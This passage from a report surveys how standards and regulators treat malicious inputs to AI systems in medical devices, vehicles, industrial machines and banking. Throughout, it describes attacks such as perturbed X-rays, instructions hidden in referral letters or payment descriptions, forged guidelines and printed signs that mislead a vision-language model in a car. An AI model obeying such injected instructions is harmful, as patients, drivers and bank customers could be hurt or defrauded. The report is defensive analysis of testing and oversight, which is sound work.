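| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security threats to AI systems | Still a draft in May 2026 |

EN 18286 is the first published standard that supports the EU AI Act, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes legal effect. The standard covers how a company manages quality, so following it does not show that a particular model resists attacks. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, lists the comment date for the draft standard on accuracy and robustness on its page *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025).

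The standard most relevant to attacks is the cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It has clauses on choosing attacks, stating what the attacker knows, red-team testing (in which people play the attacker), acceptance criteria and the events that should trigger a new test. It covers most of the steps above, but three features limit what compliance would prove.

- It deals only with security problems specific to AI. Ordinary computer security and human oversight are outside its scope, so a system could meet it without anyone having tested whether the pharmacist notices a wrong dose.
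- Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another one and justify the choice in its documentation.
- It offers no guarantee against all possible attacks.

The draft's definitions also need care. Its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with data that a model retrieves while in use, so it would cover a forged guideline in the clinic's library even though the attacker never touched the training data. The draft defines an adversarial example as a small perturbation, so changing a glucose reading from 90 to 300 would not qualify, though it could fit the broader category of model evasion.

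The planned publication date comes from the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, and it could slip. A temporary rule in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) lets the two bodies skip the final vote on an AI standard after a positive consultation and leave the comments for the next edition. If they do that here, testers may have to work with a first edition that contains faults reviewers have already pointed out.

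### What an assurance case can claim

An assurance case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. A good one makes a claim narrow enough for a test to support. For the clinic, it might be that a patient with ten tries has at most a 5 per cent chance of getting severely harmful advice past every check. The claim depends on several things being true:

1. The list of inputs and of people who can write to them is complete.
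2. The tested attacks represent what such a patient could do.
3. About 585 independent trials of the whole system produced no severe harm.
4. The judge would have recognised severe harm.
5. The clinic really does stop attackers after ten tries.
6. The version in use is the version that was tested.

The trials establish only the third point. The clinic can check the first and the last three by inspection or further tests. The second is the weakest because nobody can sample from attacks that don't exist yet. The assurance case should therefore list the evidence that would overturn it, such as a newly published attack that works on a similar system.

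A fixed limit can support a claim that covers even unknown attacks, such as "the software outside the model can't issue a dose above 10 milligrams." The clinic must still show that the software works and that an attacker can't change it, but engineers already know how to do both. The claim doesn't cover smaller doses that are still harmful. A sensible assurance case would use fixed limits for the worst outcomes and test statistics for the rest.

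### Whether more robustness is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues argue that the likelihood and cost of attacks should decide how much an organisation spends on robust models. Their calculation, described earlier, assumes that every attack on a normal model succeeds. Test results can replace that assumption. If a defence lowers the attack success rate from *s*₀ to *s*₁, a small extension of their formula gives the largest loss of ordinary accuracy worth accepting:

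*z* = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*c*ₐ / *c*ₙ) × (*s*₀ − *s*₁)

Suppose attackers target 0.1 per cent of decisions, a successful attack costs 50 times as much as an ordinary mistake, and a defence cuts the attackers' success rate from 40 to 10 per cent. The defence is worthwhile if it lowers accuracy by less than about 1.5 percentage points. If attacks are a tenth as common, the limit is about 0.15 points.

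The hardest number to find is *p*, the share of decisions that are attacked. Raff and colleagues recommend having experts check a random sample of decisions to set an upper bound on it. If they examine 3,000 decisions and find no attack, *p* is below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With the costs above, that would be enough to reject a defence that loses ten percentage points of accuracy, but not one that loses one point. The bound is reliable only if the experts can recognise an attack, which is doubtful for a payment designed to look ordinary.

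An audit also measures only past attacks. Criminals may ignore a system until somebody finds a method that works, and then use it repeatedly. One false report in a shared feed can affect many decisions in a single day, even while the long-run average is close to zero. These risks justify continued auditing, but not a large loss of accuracy in every system now. An operator could test a more robust version in advance and switch to it if the audits begin to find attacks.

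## Safety approval of medical devices, vehicles and robots

The law requires companies that make medical devices, cars and industrial machines to gather evidence that a product is safe before they sell it, so they have less freedom than the clinic in the last section, which set its own acceptance level. Regulators in these fields treat a malicious input as a security hazard, meaning a way for somebody to cause physical harm through the product. The rules therefore don't cover attacks that only cost money, or attacks on software that isn't sold as part of a regulated product.

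### The American law on connected devices

The main American provision is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers "cyber devices". As the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines it, a cyber device includes software, can connect to the internet and has technical features that could be vulnerable to attack. A company that applies to sell one must do three main things:

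- submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device goes on sale
- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and supply patches, which must come as soon as possible for critical flaws
- list the device's software components, including those from other companies.

The section took effect on 29 March 2023. Won and Shapiro explained in *It's the Law Now* (2023) that from that October the section would be on the checklist the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to refuse incomplete applications.

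The statute specifies no test and no acceptable rate of successful attacks. The details are in guidance, most recently the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued in final form that February. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the revision as an update for minor changes and technical clarifications. Manufacturers don't have to follow the recommendations and may satisfy the law in another way. But the FDA interprets the law broadly. It counts a USB port as an ability to connect to the internet, because somebody could use the port that way even if the maker never intended it. A scanner that a hospital keeps offline can therefore be a cyber device.

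### What the FDA asks manufacturers to show

Manufacturers start with a threat model of the device and everything it connects to. The FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, block or repeat any message on it. Raff and colleagues doubt that such an intruder would target scans, but under this approach the manufacturer doesn't have to decide whether they are right. The FDA argues that nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents, so manufacturers should rate each flaw by how easily an attacker could exploit it.

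Rating exploitability removes the need to estimate the share of decisions that attackers target, which was the hardest number to estimate in the last section's calculation. This helps with medical devices, where the record of almost no known attacks would otherwise seem to justify doing nothing. But a manufacturer can't use an exploitability rating to work out how much ordinary accuracy to give up for a more robust model.

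The FDA also wants separate assessments of safety and security, because an attacker can repeatedly trigger a fault that is otherwise rare. Suppose a scan classifier fails on a pattern that occurs naturally in one scan in 100,000. A safety engineer might reasonably accept that failure rate, but if an attacker can add the pattern to any scan, the fault could affect every patient.

The manufacturer then describes the system's security in at least four "views", each with diagrams and an explanation. The last column of this table applies each view to the glucose system described earlier.

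| View | What it describes | In the glucose system |
|---|---|---|
| Global system | The device and all its connections | Sensor, phone, cloud model and pump |
| Multi-patient harm | How the system resists an attack that could hurt many people | An intruder in the cloud changes every user's prediction |
| Updates and patches | The whole path from the update server to the device | How new software reaches the phone and pump |
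| Security use cases | Each function through which an attack could affect safety | Sending a reading, calculating a dose, delivering it |

The multi-patient view is particularly useful because it makes the manufacturer consider simultaneous failures. The FDA's example is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart at once and there are too few staff to watch the patients.

The FDA recommends testing devices with malformed and unexpected inputs, searching for known flaws, and running penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the system. The test report should describe the testers' independence and expertise, what they tested, and how long they tested it. The FDA also recommends continuing to test after release, for example once a year.

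Some of the recommendations directly address false data. The guidance says verifying the source of information is especially important for connections such as the one between a glucose monitor and an automated insulin pump. Proper verification would defeat an attacker who changes readings on their way to the phone. But the FDA warns that cryptographic checks verify that data are unaltered, not that they are valid, so it also recommends checking that values fall within safe limits. That would reject an impossible glucose reading but not a false reading of 300, which is possible.

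The FDA lists algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections unchanged among those unlikely to affect cybersecurity, so manufacturers can submit much less security documentation for them. This makes sense for passwords and encryption, but a retrained classifier may be vulnerable to quite different perturbations from the old one. The FDA can still ask about this, since it says it will consider known concerns whatever the change. But a manufacturer that follows the list could release a new model without repeating any attack tests.

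### The draft guidance on attacks against models

The FDA deals with such attacks more directly in a January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It lists seven AI risks that a cyberattack could create or worsen, including model evasion, in which attackers "intentionally craft or modify input samples to deceive models". That description covers perturbation attacks well but prompt injection less well, because the draft describes the result as an incorrect classification, and a language model can do harm by giving bad advice.

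The draft calls for at least two kinds of test, penetration testing and fuzz testing. A fuzz test feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see if any make it fail. This is good at finding crashes, but it may miss attacks that use perturbed scans, because those scans are well-formed images.

Even fuzz tests that used valid images would be a poor way to find perturbations. In the linear model described earlier, the attacker had to move the score about 19 times as far as random changes of the same size typically did. Testers could try billions of random changes of that size and find none that worked, while someone who knew the weights could calculate one immediately. A penetration test could include calculated attacks, but the draft does not specify them, and testers skilled at breaking into networks may have no experience of attacking models.

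The draft suggests two possible defences against evasion: adversarial training and strict checks that inputs fit expected patterns. Under the draft, manufacturers should also explain how they handled any loss of accuracy. But the cybersecurity section sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed.

Other parts of the draft would improve the evidence indirectly. Manufacturers would have to explain any difference between the model they tested and the one they release, so that the FDA could check that nobody had adjusted the model to suit the test. They might also need data from at least three clinical sites, though that data would mainly show how the model performs on ordinary patients, not under attack.

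The draft also describes plans for monitoring devices in use, including for shifts in their input data. Such monitoring could reveal a fault that affects many patients but would probably miss a targeted attack. If a classifier normally misses 5 of every 100 collapsed lungs, and an attack causes a sixth miss one month, the increase looks like chance. The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices cleared as equivalent to an existing one.

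The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, although the FDA had put the final version on its second-tier list for the 2026 fiscal year. In April, Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, still planned to issue it, according to MedTech Dive. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which runs until the end of September 2027.

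Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's questions about the security of AI devices, including some with only a USB port. The law firm gives no figures, and its examples concern training data and personal information, so it's unclear how often the FDA asks about malicious inputs to a finished model.

### AAMI's list of threats

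The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for health technology, offers manufacturers more specific guidance. The FDA already points to two AAMI documents, TIR57 and SW96, for managing security risks in general. AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (CR515, 2025) adds 26 pages on machine learning. According to Hogan Lovells, it describes 15 types of threat, including the manipulation of a model's predictions and the use of crafted inputs to cause wrong classifications during use. ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025* explains that CR515 covers only threats that are unique to machine learning or affect it differently, so a manufacturer also needs SW96.

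CR515 is a consensus report, which is shorter than a standard. AAMI (2026) chose this form because threats were developing quickly. According to 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment staff, the FDA recognised the report from 19 February 2026, so manufacturers can cite it in their applications. This recognition makes it harder for them to argue that a perturbed scan was unforeseeable, but including a threat in an assessment is much easier than showing that a device resists it.

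### An altered scan under the American rules

Suppose a company applies to sell software that moves chest X-rays with signs of a collapsed lung to the front of the reading queue. An attacker perturbs one X-ray so that the software classifies it as healthy. In the 2018 experiment described earlier, this worked on every X-ray that the classifier had labelled correctly. The company's evidence would show different things depending on where the attacker made the change.

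| Where the attacker alters the X-ray | Evidence the FDA would want | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| On the hospital network | A threat model with a hostile network, and tests that the software rejects altered files | Little, if the scanner signs its images |
| On the computer attached to the scanner | An analysis of connected equipment and its known flaws | A false image that the computer signs as genuine |
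| While taking the image | Checks on image quality and validity | A real image taken from a misleading angle |

The first row describes the strongest part of the regime, because the company has to assume that the network is hostile and a test can show directly whether an altered file gets through. But many hospitals have old scanners that can't sign images. For those hospitals, the company would have to protect the connection some other way, or tell the hospital about the remaining risk and what to do about it.

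In the second row, the company depends on equipment that another manufacturer may have supplied. A threat model of the whole system should identify weaknesses such as the Windows 7 computer sold with IDx-DR's camera. The FDA also wants the end-of-support date for every software component in the device. But a hospital may keep using an old computer even after it has been identified.

None of this evidence measures how easily a perturbation that reaches the classifier would fool it. A company could pass the fuzz and penetration tests without calculating any perturbations. A thorough reviewer might rely on the draft guidance or CR515 to ask the company to test the classifier against them. The company might then report, for example, that adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 50 per cent and lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs by five percentage points. Neither document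 sets a threshold for deciding whether that is good enough.

Comparing a new device with an older one may miss a perturbation attack, because the FDA looks for risks that the older device did not have and a perturbation may fool both. But the FDA also considers newly discovered threats. In its own example, it would probably reject a nursing-station alarm that lacked the encryption needed against a recent threat if the manufacturer's extra data were inadequate. It could treat a device vulnerable to a demonstrated perturbation attack in the same way.

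These rules largely do not cover the dishonest clinic described earlier, which perturbs its own patient's image to get paid by an insurer. If the insurer's software decides only on payment, it may not be a medical device, in which case no device regulator would examine it.

### European and British device rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, also treats security as part of safety. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, with risk management that includes information security. They must also specify the security measures the device needs to run as intended, including protection against unauthorised access. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body reviews evidence before sale. These rules cover an intruder who alters a scan, but it is less clear that they cover a patterned patch on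 a camera lens, because the person who attaches it may be entitled to use the camera. From August 2028, Article 15 of the AI Act will add an explicit requirement about malicious inputs.

Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on EU directives that predate today's AI. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has been working on new rules for software. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* shows that in October 2026 American and British regulators were still developing frameworks better suited to generative AI, which includes language models.

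### Clinical software and chatbots outside approval

Many of the language models attacked in the medical experiments described earlier never went through device approval. In the United States, whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended use. A general chatbot that its maker offers for writing and answering questions does not become a medical device merely because people ask it about their symptoms. The models that recommended thalidomide in simulated consultations were commercial models of this kind.

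American law also exempts some software that advises health professionals. Broadly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must support a professional's decision, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its advice. A model that classifies X-rays fails the first condition and remains a device. An assistant that reads notes and guidelines for a doctor may be exempt.

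The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in 2026. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software*, consider the most important change to be how the guidance treats software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 version, only software that gave doctors a list of options could qualify. The FDA now plans not to enforce the device rules on software that gives one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

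The exemption depends on the doctor as a safeguard, which information injection weakens. If a forged guideline has misled the assistant, a doctor who reviews the basis for its advice will find that same guideline, and it will appear to support the recommendation.

The FDA is considering rules for generative AI that counts as a medical device. In August it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) and asked for views on how to assess risk, evaluate devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers, describes a proposed scheme in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The scheme has two axes: how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Both matter for an attack, but neither shows who can write to the input. An assistant that reads only a clinic's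 own records could score the same on both axes as one that also reads letters from strangers, although the second is much easier to attack.

The paper attracted more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the FDA has not yet turned it into guidance. The Chamber supports the two-axis idea but wants it refined. It also asks the FDA not to extend the idea to software that the law excludes from the definition of a device.

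### What hospitals do instead

When no regulator has reviewed a system's resistance to attack, the hospital that buys it has to judge the evidence. 24x7 suggests that hospitals can use CR515 as a reference when they evaluate a vendor's claims about threat models and updates. This helps a hospital ask better questions, such as whether the vendor has tested the current version with instructions hidden in referral letters, but it doesn't oblige the vendor to answer them.

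England has a more formal system. Under the health service's clinical safety standard DCB0160, an organisation that introduces health software appoints a clinician to oversee its safety, keeps a log of hazards and writes a safety case. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers the manufacturer. A hospital could list "forged guideline raises a dose" as a hazard and record the pharmacist's check and a fixed dose limit as controls. The standards apply whether or not the software is a medical device, so they can cover an assistant that device approval doesn't. But they address clinical risk management in general, and a hospital without security specialists might not think of this kind of attack.

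Hospitals also build their own models, and a large academic hospital may have the staff to test a model but not to prepare a commercial device application. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues for a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He wants neither to regulate them as commercial devices nor to leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Such a framework could require tests against malicious inputs at the hospital that uses the model, with its real letters, staff and limits.

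### Cars and false signals

Vehicle regulators first addressed the risk of someone hacking a car's electronics. UN Regulation 155, adopted in 2020, now applies to all new cars sold in the EU. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a system for managing cybersecurity. For each type of vehicle, it must also assess the risks, introduce protections and test them before an authority grants approval. It must then monitor for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

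An annex to the regulation lists threats that the assessment must include. Several involve false inputs without any break-in to the car's software. For example, an attacker might imitate messages that the vehicle receives, such as satellite-navigation signals, or interfere with the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a sensor in the gearbox. The regulation therefore covers some kinds of false data injection.

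It applies less clearly to printed signs. The annex doesn't name signs or patches designed to mislead a camera. Its protection against false messages is to verify that they are authentic and unaltered, but a car can't verify where a printed sign came from. However, the manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", and published attacks make it hard to argue that a misleading sign isn't one.

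The assessment usually follows ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard published in 2021. Engineers identify what needs protection, describe how an attack could cause damage, rate the damage and judge how feasible the attack is. They can judge feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge of the vehicle, opportunity and equipment the attacker needs. Damage and feasibility together determine the risk and whether the company has to reduce it.

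ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It deals with harm from an AI component's errors and inadequate outputs, including those that occur when nothing is broken. A typical case would be a model that follows an advertisement because it looks like an instruction. The document builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation. ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards. A deliberately misleading sign may therefore go unaddressed if safety engineers regard it as an attack and security engineers regard it as a perception error.

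### A printed sign under the vehicle rules

Suppose a car uses a vision-language model to decide whether to move forward, and someone attaches a printed sign to the vehicle ahead, as in the experiment with a small robotic car described earlier. A manufacturer following ISO/SAE 21434 could assess the attack as follows.

1. The possible damage is a collision with injuries, so the rating for harm is severe.
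2. The attacker has to find effective wording, which may take expertise and queries to a similar model.
3. Anyone can then print the sign and put it where a car will see it, with no access to the car.
4. The attack is therefore fairly feasible, especially once somebody publishes a sign that works, and the company has to reduce the risk.

The second step could change the result considerably. The attack may seem difficult if the engineers assume that every attacker must design a new sign, but almost anyone can carry it out with a design that is already public.

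A more basic problem is that engineers using the method look for harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of something in the vehicle. When the attack is a printed sign, the camera works properly and its data are intact. The engineers can still treat the driving decision as the thing to protect, but a team that thinks mainly about wireless links and control units might leave the sign out. The approval authority would then receive an assessment that looks complete, along with good results from tests that never included such a sign.

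If the team includes the attack in its assessment, the authority should receive that assessment, a description of the protections and evidence that they work. An independent distance sensor that can stop the car would be a stronger protection than an instruction to ignore text. A test with a fixed collection of signs would show little about how well the car withstands an adaptive attack. None of these documents specifies how many attempts the car must withstand.

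Regulation 155 does not apply automatically in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government has not joined the UN agreement behind the regulation. Approval in Europe is therefore weak evidence of how an American driverless taxi would respond to an attack. The regulation does not cover delivery drones in any country because they come under aviation law.

### Robots and industrial machines

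The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, goes further than the vehicle rules in one respect, because it requires a machine's control system to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". The wording does not limit these attempts to break-ins, so it could also cover a false sensor reading or a note that makes a robot swing a heavy box towards a worker. As adopted, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

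The phrase "hazardous situation" also sets the rule's main limit. A misplaced item, as in the sorting experiment, could be expensive in a warehouse but would rarely hurt anyone, so this rule would not require the manufacturer to prevent it. A wrongly sorted box of medicines could hurt a patient later, but machinery rules mainly protect people near the machine.

The manufacturer of a sorting robot would have to assess its hazards and show that protections such as speed limits, barriers and emergency stops work. This evidence can be strong, as with the fixed limits described earlier. But a robot could pass even if its model obeys every note, provided that the separate protections prevent injury. This seems reasonable for physical safety, and the protections are much easier to test than the model.

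Most manufacturers assess their own machines. The regulation requires an independent assessment for some high-risk categories, including safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. It is unclear how far this requirement covers a model that stops learning before sale, as most current vision-language models do. A separate provision requires that connecting another device to a machine not create a hazard, but this would not help against an attack that uses a written note, because no device is connected.

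### Routing, dispatch and forecasting

None of these regimes requires approval for a delivery firm's route planner, dispatch program or demand forecast, because these programs are not medical devices, vehicles or machines. They mostly affect money and time, and when they contribute to an injury, they usually do so indirectly, through other decisions. A false traffic report might send 50 vans into a jam and make a courier late with a blood sample, but no product regulator would have examined the planner beforehand.

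Some general laws cover parts of this software. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require security measures and updates for digital products, which could include planning programs that companies sell. The act doesn't cover a program that a delivery firm writes only for itself, because the firm doesn't put it on the market. For most covered products, the maker assesses its own compliance. The act would also be a weak protection against false data injection, because a planner with no security flaw can still receive a false travel time from a properly connected phone.

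The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assign tasks to workers according to their individual behaviour or personal traits, so a dispatch program that gives more jobs to drivers with good records might have to meet Article 15 from December 2027. A program that considers only location and travel time probably would not, although it is more exposed to a driver who reports a false position. The list also includes safety components for managing road traffic, but an ordinary delivery planner doesn't control traffic.

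A firm that wants evidence about its planner has to ask for it in a contract or run its own tests. It could feed the planner false positions and delays, measure how many deliveries miss their deadlines, and check whether a second source of data would have exposed the attack. No regulator would see the result, and a competitor that skipped the test could sell the same service for less.

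## Supervision of banks and trading firms

A bank's supervisors can inspect its models for as long as it uses them, whereas no regulator has to examine a delivery firm's route planner. Supervisors mostly assess the bank's model risk management, meaning how well it controls the risk that its models are wrong. They seldom approve a particular model, as a medical device regulator does before a sale.

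### What model risk management was built to catch

American supervisors set out this discipline in 2011 in a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The other two were the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The discipline has four main parts:

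- An inventory records the models that the bank uses or is developing, with enough detail to understand their risks.
- Validation tests whether a model performs as expected, normally before its first use. Reviewers examine the design and compare the model's outputs with what later happened.
- Independent challenge, which the agencies call "effective challenge", is criticism from objective experts with enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.
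- Monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers, data and markets change.

These practices are good at finding a model that was wrong from the start or has gone out of date. Suppose a credit model predicts that 60 of 2,000 borrowers will default, and 120 do. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the bank would adjust or rebuild the model.

A deliberate attacker may leave no such trace. A few frauds designed to evade the model would look like chance additions to those it normally misses, as with the extra missed collapsed lung described earlier. The attacker has found a weakness that existed when the bank validated the model but that past payments rarely exposed, so the attack involves no change in the model or the bank's customers.

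The sections of SR 26-2 on development, validation, monitoring and governance do not mention attackers, but one passage is still relevant to attacks. The agencies advise banks to assess risk across all their models together, including the risk that several models fail at once because they rely on the same data. A bank that did so might notice that one false data feed could mislead its credit, fraud and trading models on the same day.

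Validators are free to add calculated attacks to the usual tests. This is harder with a model from an outside supplier, because the supplier may keep the code and data secret. The bank's testers would then have to attack the model using only its answers, or persuade the supplier to run the full-knowledge test.

### What SR 26-2 leaves out

SR 26-2 does not set an enforceable standard, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies say in a footnote that they can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

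Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies still expect each bank to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance excludes. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this exclusion among the main changes from 2011, along with a narrower definition of a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates".

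| System | Position under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|
| Fraud or credit classifier | Covered |
| Detector that scores text for signs of prompt injection | Probably covered, if it generates no text |
| Banking assistant or trading agent built on a language model | Excluded |
| Fixed limit on the size of a payment | Excluded, as a simple rule |

A bank could therefore validate the detector under the guidance but not the assistant that the detector protects.

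In its own notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. It added that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

### The Comptroller's "Super Intelligence" framework

Seven months later, on 4 November 2026, the OCC announced a framework on the excluded systems in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). James M. Gallagher, the chief national bank examiner, signed it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC discloses that it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

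Following an executive order published on 2 October 2026, the OCC uses "super intelligence" in the title to mean the technologies that American law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise" and "potential". The title does not refer to machines more intelligent than people. The framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 covers older kinds of model.

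The framework is a resource for examiners. It sets no expectations for banks, which do not have to assess themselves against it. Examiners can ask how AI adds to risks the bank already manages, such as fraud losses or breaches of the law, but they should not treat AI as a separate category of risk.

The framework has 16 components, including cybersecurity, testing and human control. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse increase, however sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The principle suits inference-time attacks because an attacker can do more harm through a system that can take actions.

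The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), describes each component of the framework. Under the cybersecurity component, a bank may count an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, the places where an attacker could get in or do damage. Removing an agent's power to send money would then count as a security measure. But an agent's permissions do not show who can write to each of its inputs. An examiner would have to ask about that separately, perhaps under the data component, which covers where data come from.

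The appropriate rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how important the use is. The framework contains no binding requirements, so it doesn't oblige banks to keep the attack success rate below a maximum.

The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. A human "in the loop" approves an output before the bank uses it, while a human "on the loop" watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The choice may depend on the volume of decisions as well as their consequences. If an agent makes 5,000 decisions a day and each takes two minutes to review, approving them all would occupy about 21 people full time. Watching takes fewer people, but it protects a customer only if the watcher can recognise an attack and stop the action in time.

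Two other suggestions fit attacks better than the older guidance does. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, and plans for dealing with failures may cover outside agents that use the bank's services. For instance, a customer's shopping agent might read a malicious web page and then ask the bank to pay the attacker. Even if the bank's model worked perfectly, it could still receive this fraudulent request from the right customer's software.

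### State examiners and the threshold for criticism

State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), published questions, documents and risk tiers in September 2026 that examiners may use to inspect AI. Most state-supervised banks are small. According to CSBS's *Annual Report 2025*, there are 3,472 of them with $8.38 trillion in assets, about a third of the industry's total. They average $2.4 billion in assets, far below the $30 billion at which SR 26-2 becomes most relevant.

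A list of questions may be especially useful to a small bank that buys its AI assistant and has no staff to test it with attacks. The answers can show whether the bank or its supplier has considered forged payment text, but not whether the assistant resists it.

In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC raised the threshold for supervisory warnings so that examiners would focus on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Examiners could see a bank's failure to test for attacks as a process problem until an attack succeeds. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap such policies, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

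In a May 2026 report, the OCC warned that AI makes it easier for criminals to attack banks and increases the speed and scale of their attacks, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). But defending a bank against criminals who use AI is a different task from testing whether they can mislead the bank's own AI, and progress on one may not help with the other.

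### European, British and Singaporean expectations

*Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that European regulators are also scrutinising banks' AI agents and their ability to recover from disruption. The European Union has the strongest general testing law of the places compared here. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, investment firms, trading venues and many other financial companies. All but the smallest must test the computer systems behind their important functions at least once a year.

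Authorities also select some firms for threat-led penetration testing, which normally takes place at least every three years. Testers imitate real attackers on live systems, so they can find out whether a malicious input causes an action. At a bank like Bunq, a red team could send a small payment with instructions in its description and see what the assistant does.

But DORA does not require that particular test. Testers choose their scenarios from intelligence about current threats, and few inference-time attacks on banks have been publicly documented, so they may reasonably spend their time on stolen passwords and malware instead. Article 15 of the AI Act does not fully close this gap, because the act's list of high-risk uses excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

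The Bank of England's model risk principles, in force since May 2024, share the basic structure of the American guidance: an inventory, independent validation and limits on a model's use. They mainly cover banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Unlike SR 26-2, they count systems with qualitative outputs as models, so they can apply to a language model's text. They set no specific test for malicious inputs. A separate British scheme, CBEST, tests important financial firms' resistance to attackers by imitating real attacks.

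Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, addresses the newer systems most directly. In November 2025 it proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions that explicitly cover generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses, rate each use by its impact, complexity and the firm's reliance on it, and apply controls such as testing, human oversight and cybersecurity. The central bank's older technology guidelines recommend exercises in which a team simulates an attack.

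| Place | Generative AI and agents | Route to an attack test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Outside SR 26-2, inside the OCC's guide for examiners | The bank's own judgement and examiners' questions |
| European Union | Covered like other technology under DORA | Yearly tests, and threat-led tests for selected firms |
| Britain | Can fall within the model risk principles | Validation, and CBEST for selected firms |
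| Singapore | Named in the 2025 proposal | AI testing, and simulated attacks on technology |

None of them sets a maximum attack success rate. DORA requires banks to test their important systems, which creates a regular opportunity to include the AI, while an American bank can more easily leave it out.

### Limits on orders

A trading agent that acts on a false post is subject to different rules, most of which cover orders and prices rather than models. In the United States, the Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them and to block any that exceed credit limits, are far too large or badly priced, or seem to be duplicates. When such controls failed at Knight Capital in 2012, its faulty software sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212, and the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes.

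These checks would do little against a false post, because each order looks ordinary. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, each agent sold 300 shares worth about $30,000. A sale of that size by a customer who owns the shares creates little credit risk and is not a duplicate of another customer's sale. Four hundred such sales come to about $12 million, but they may be spread across several brokers, none of which can see all of them. A broker with many of the accounts could look for a burst of identical sales, but honest customers also sell together when the news is true.

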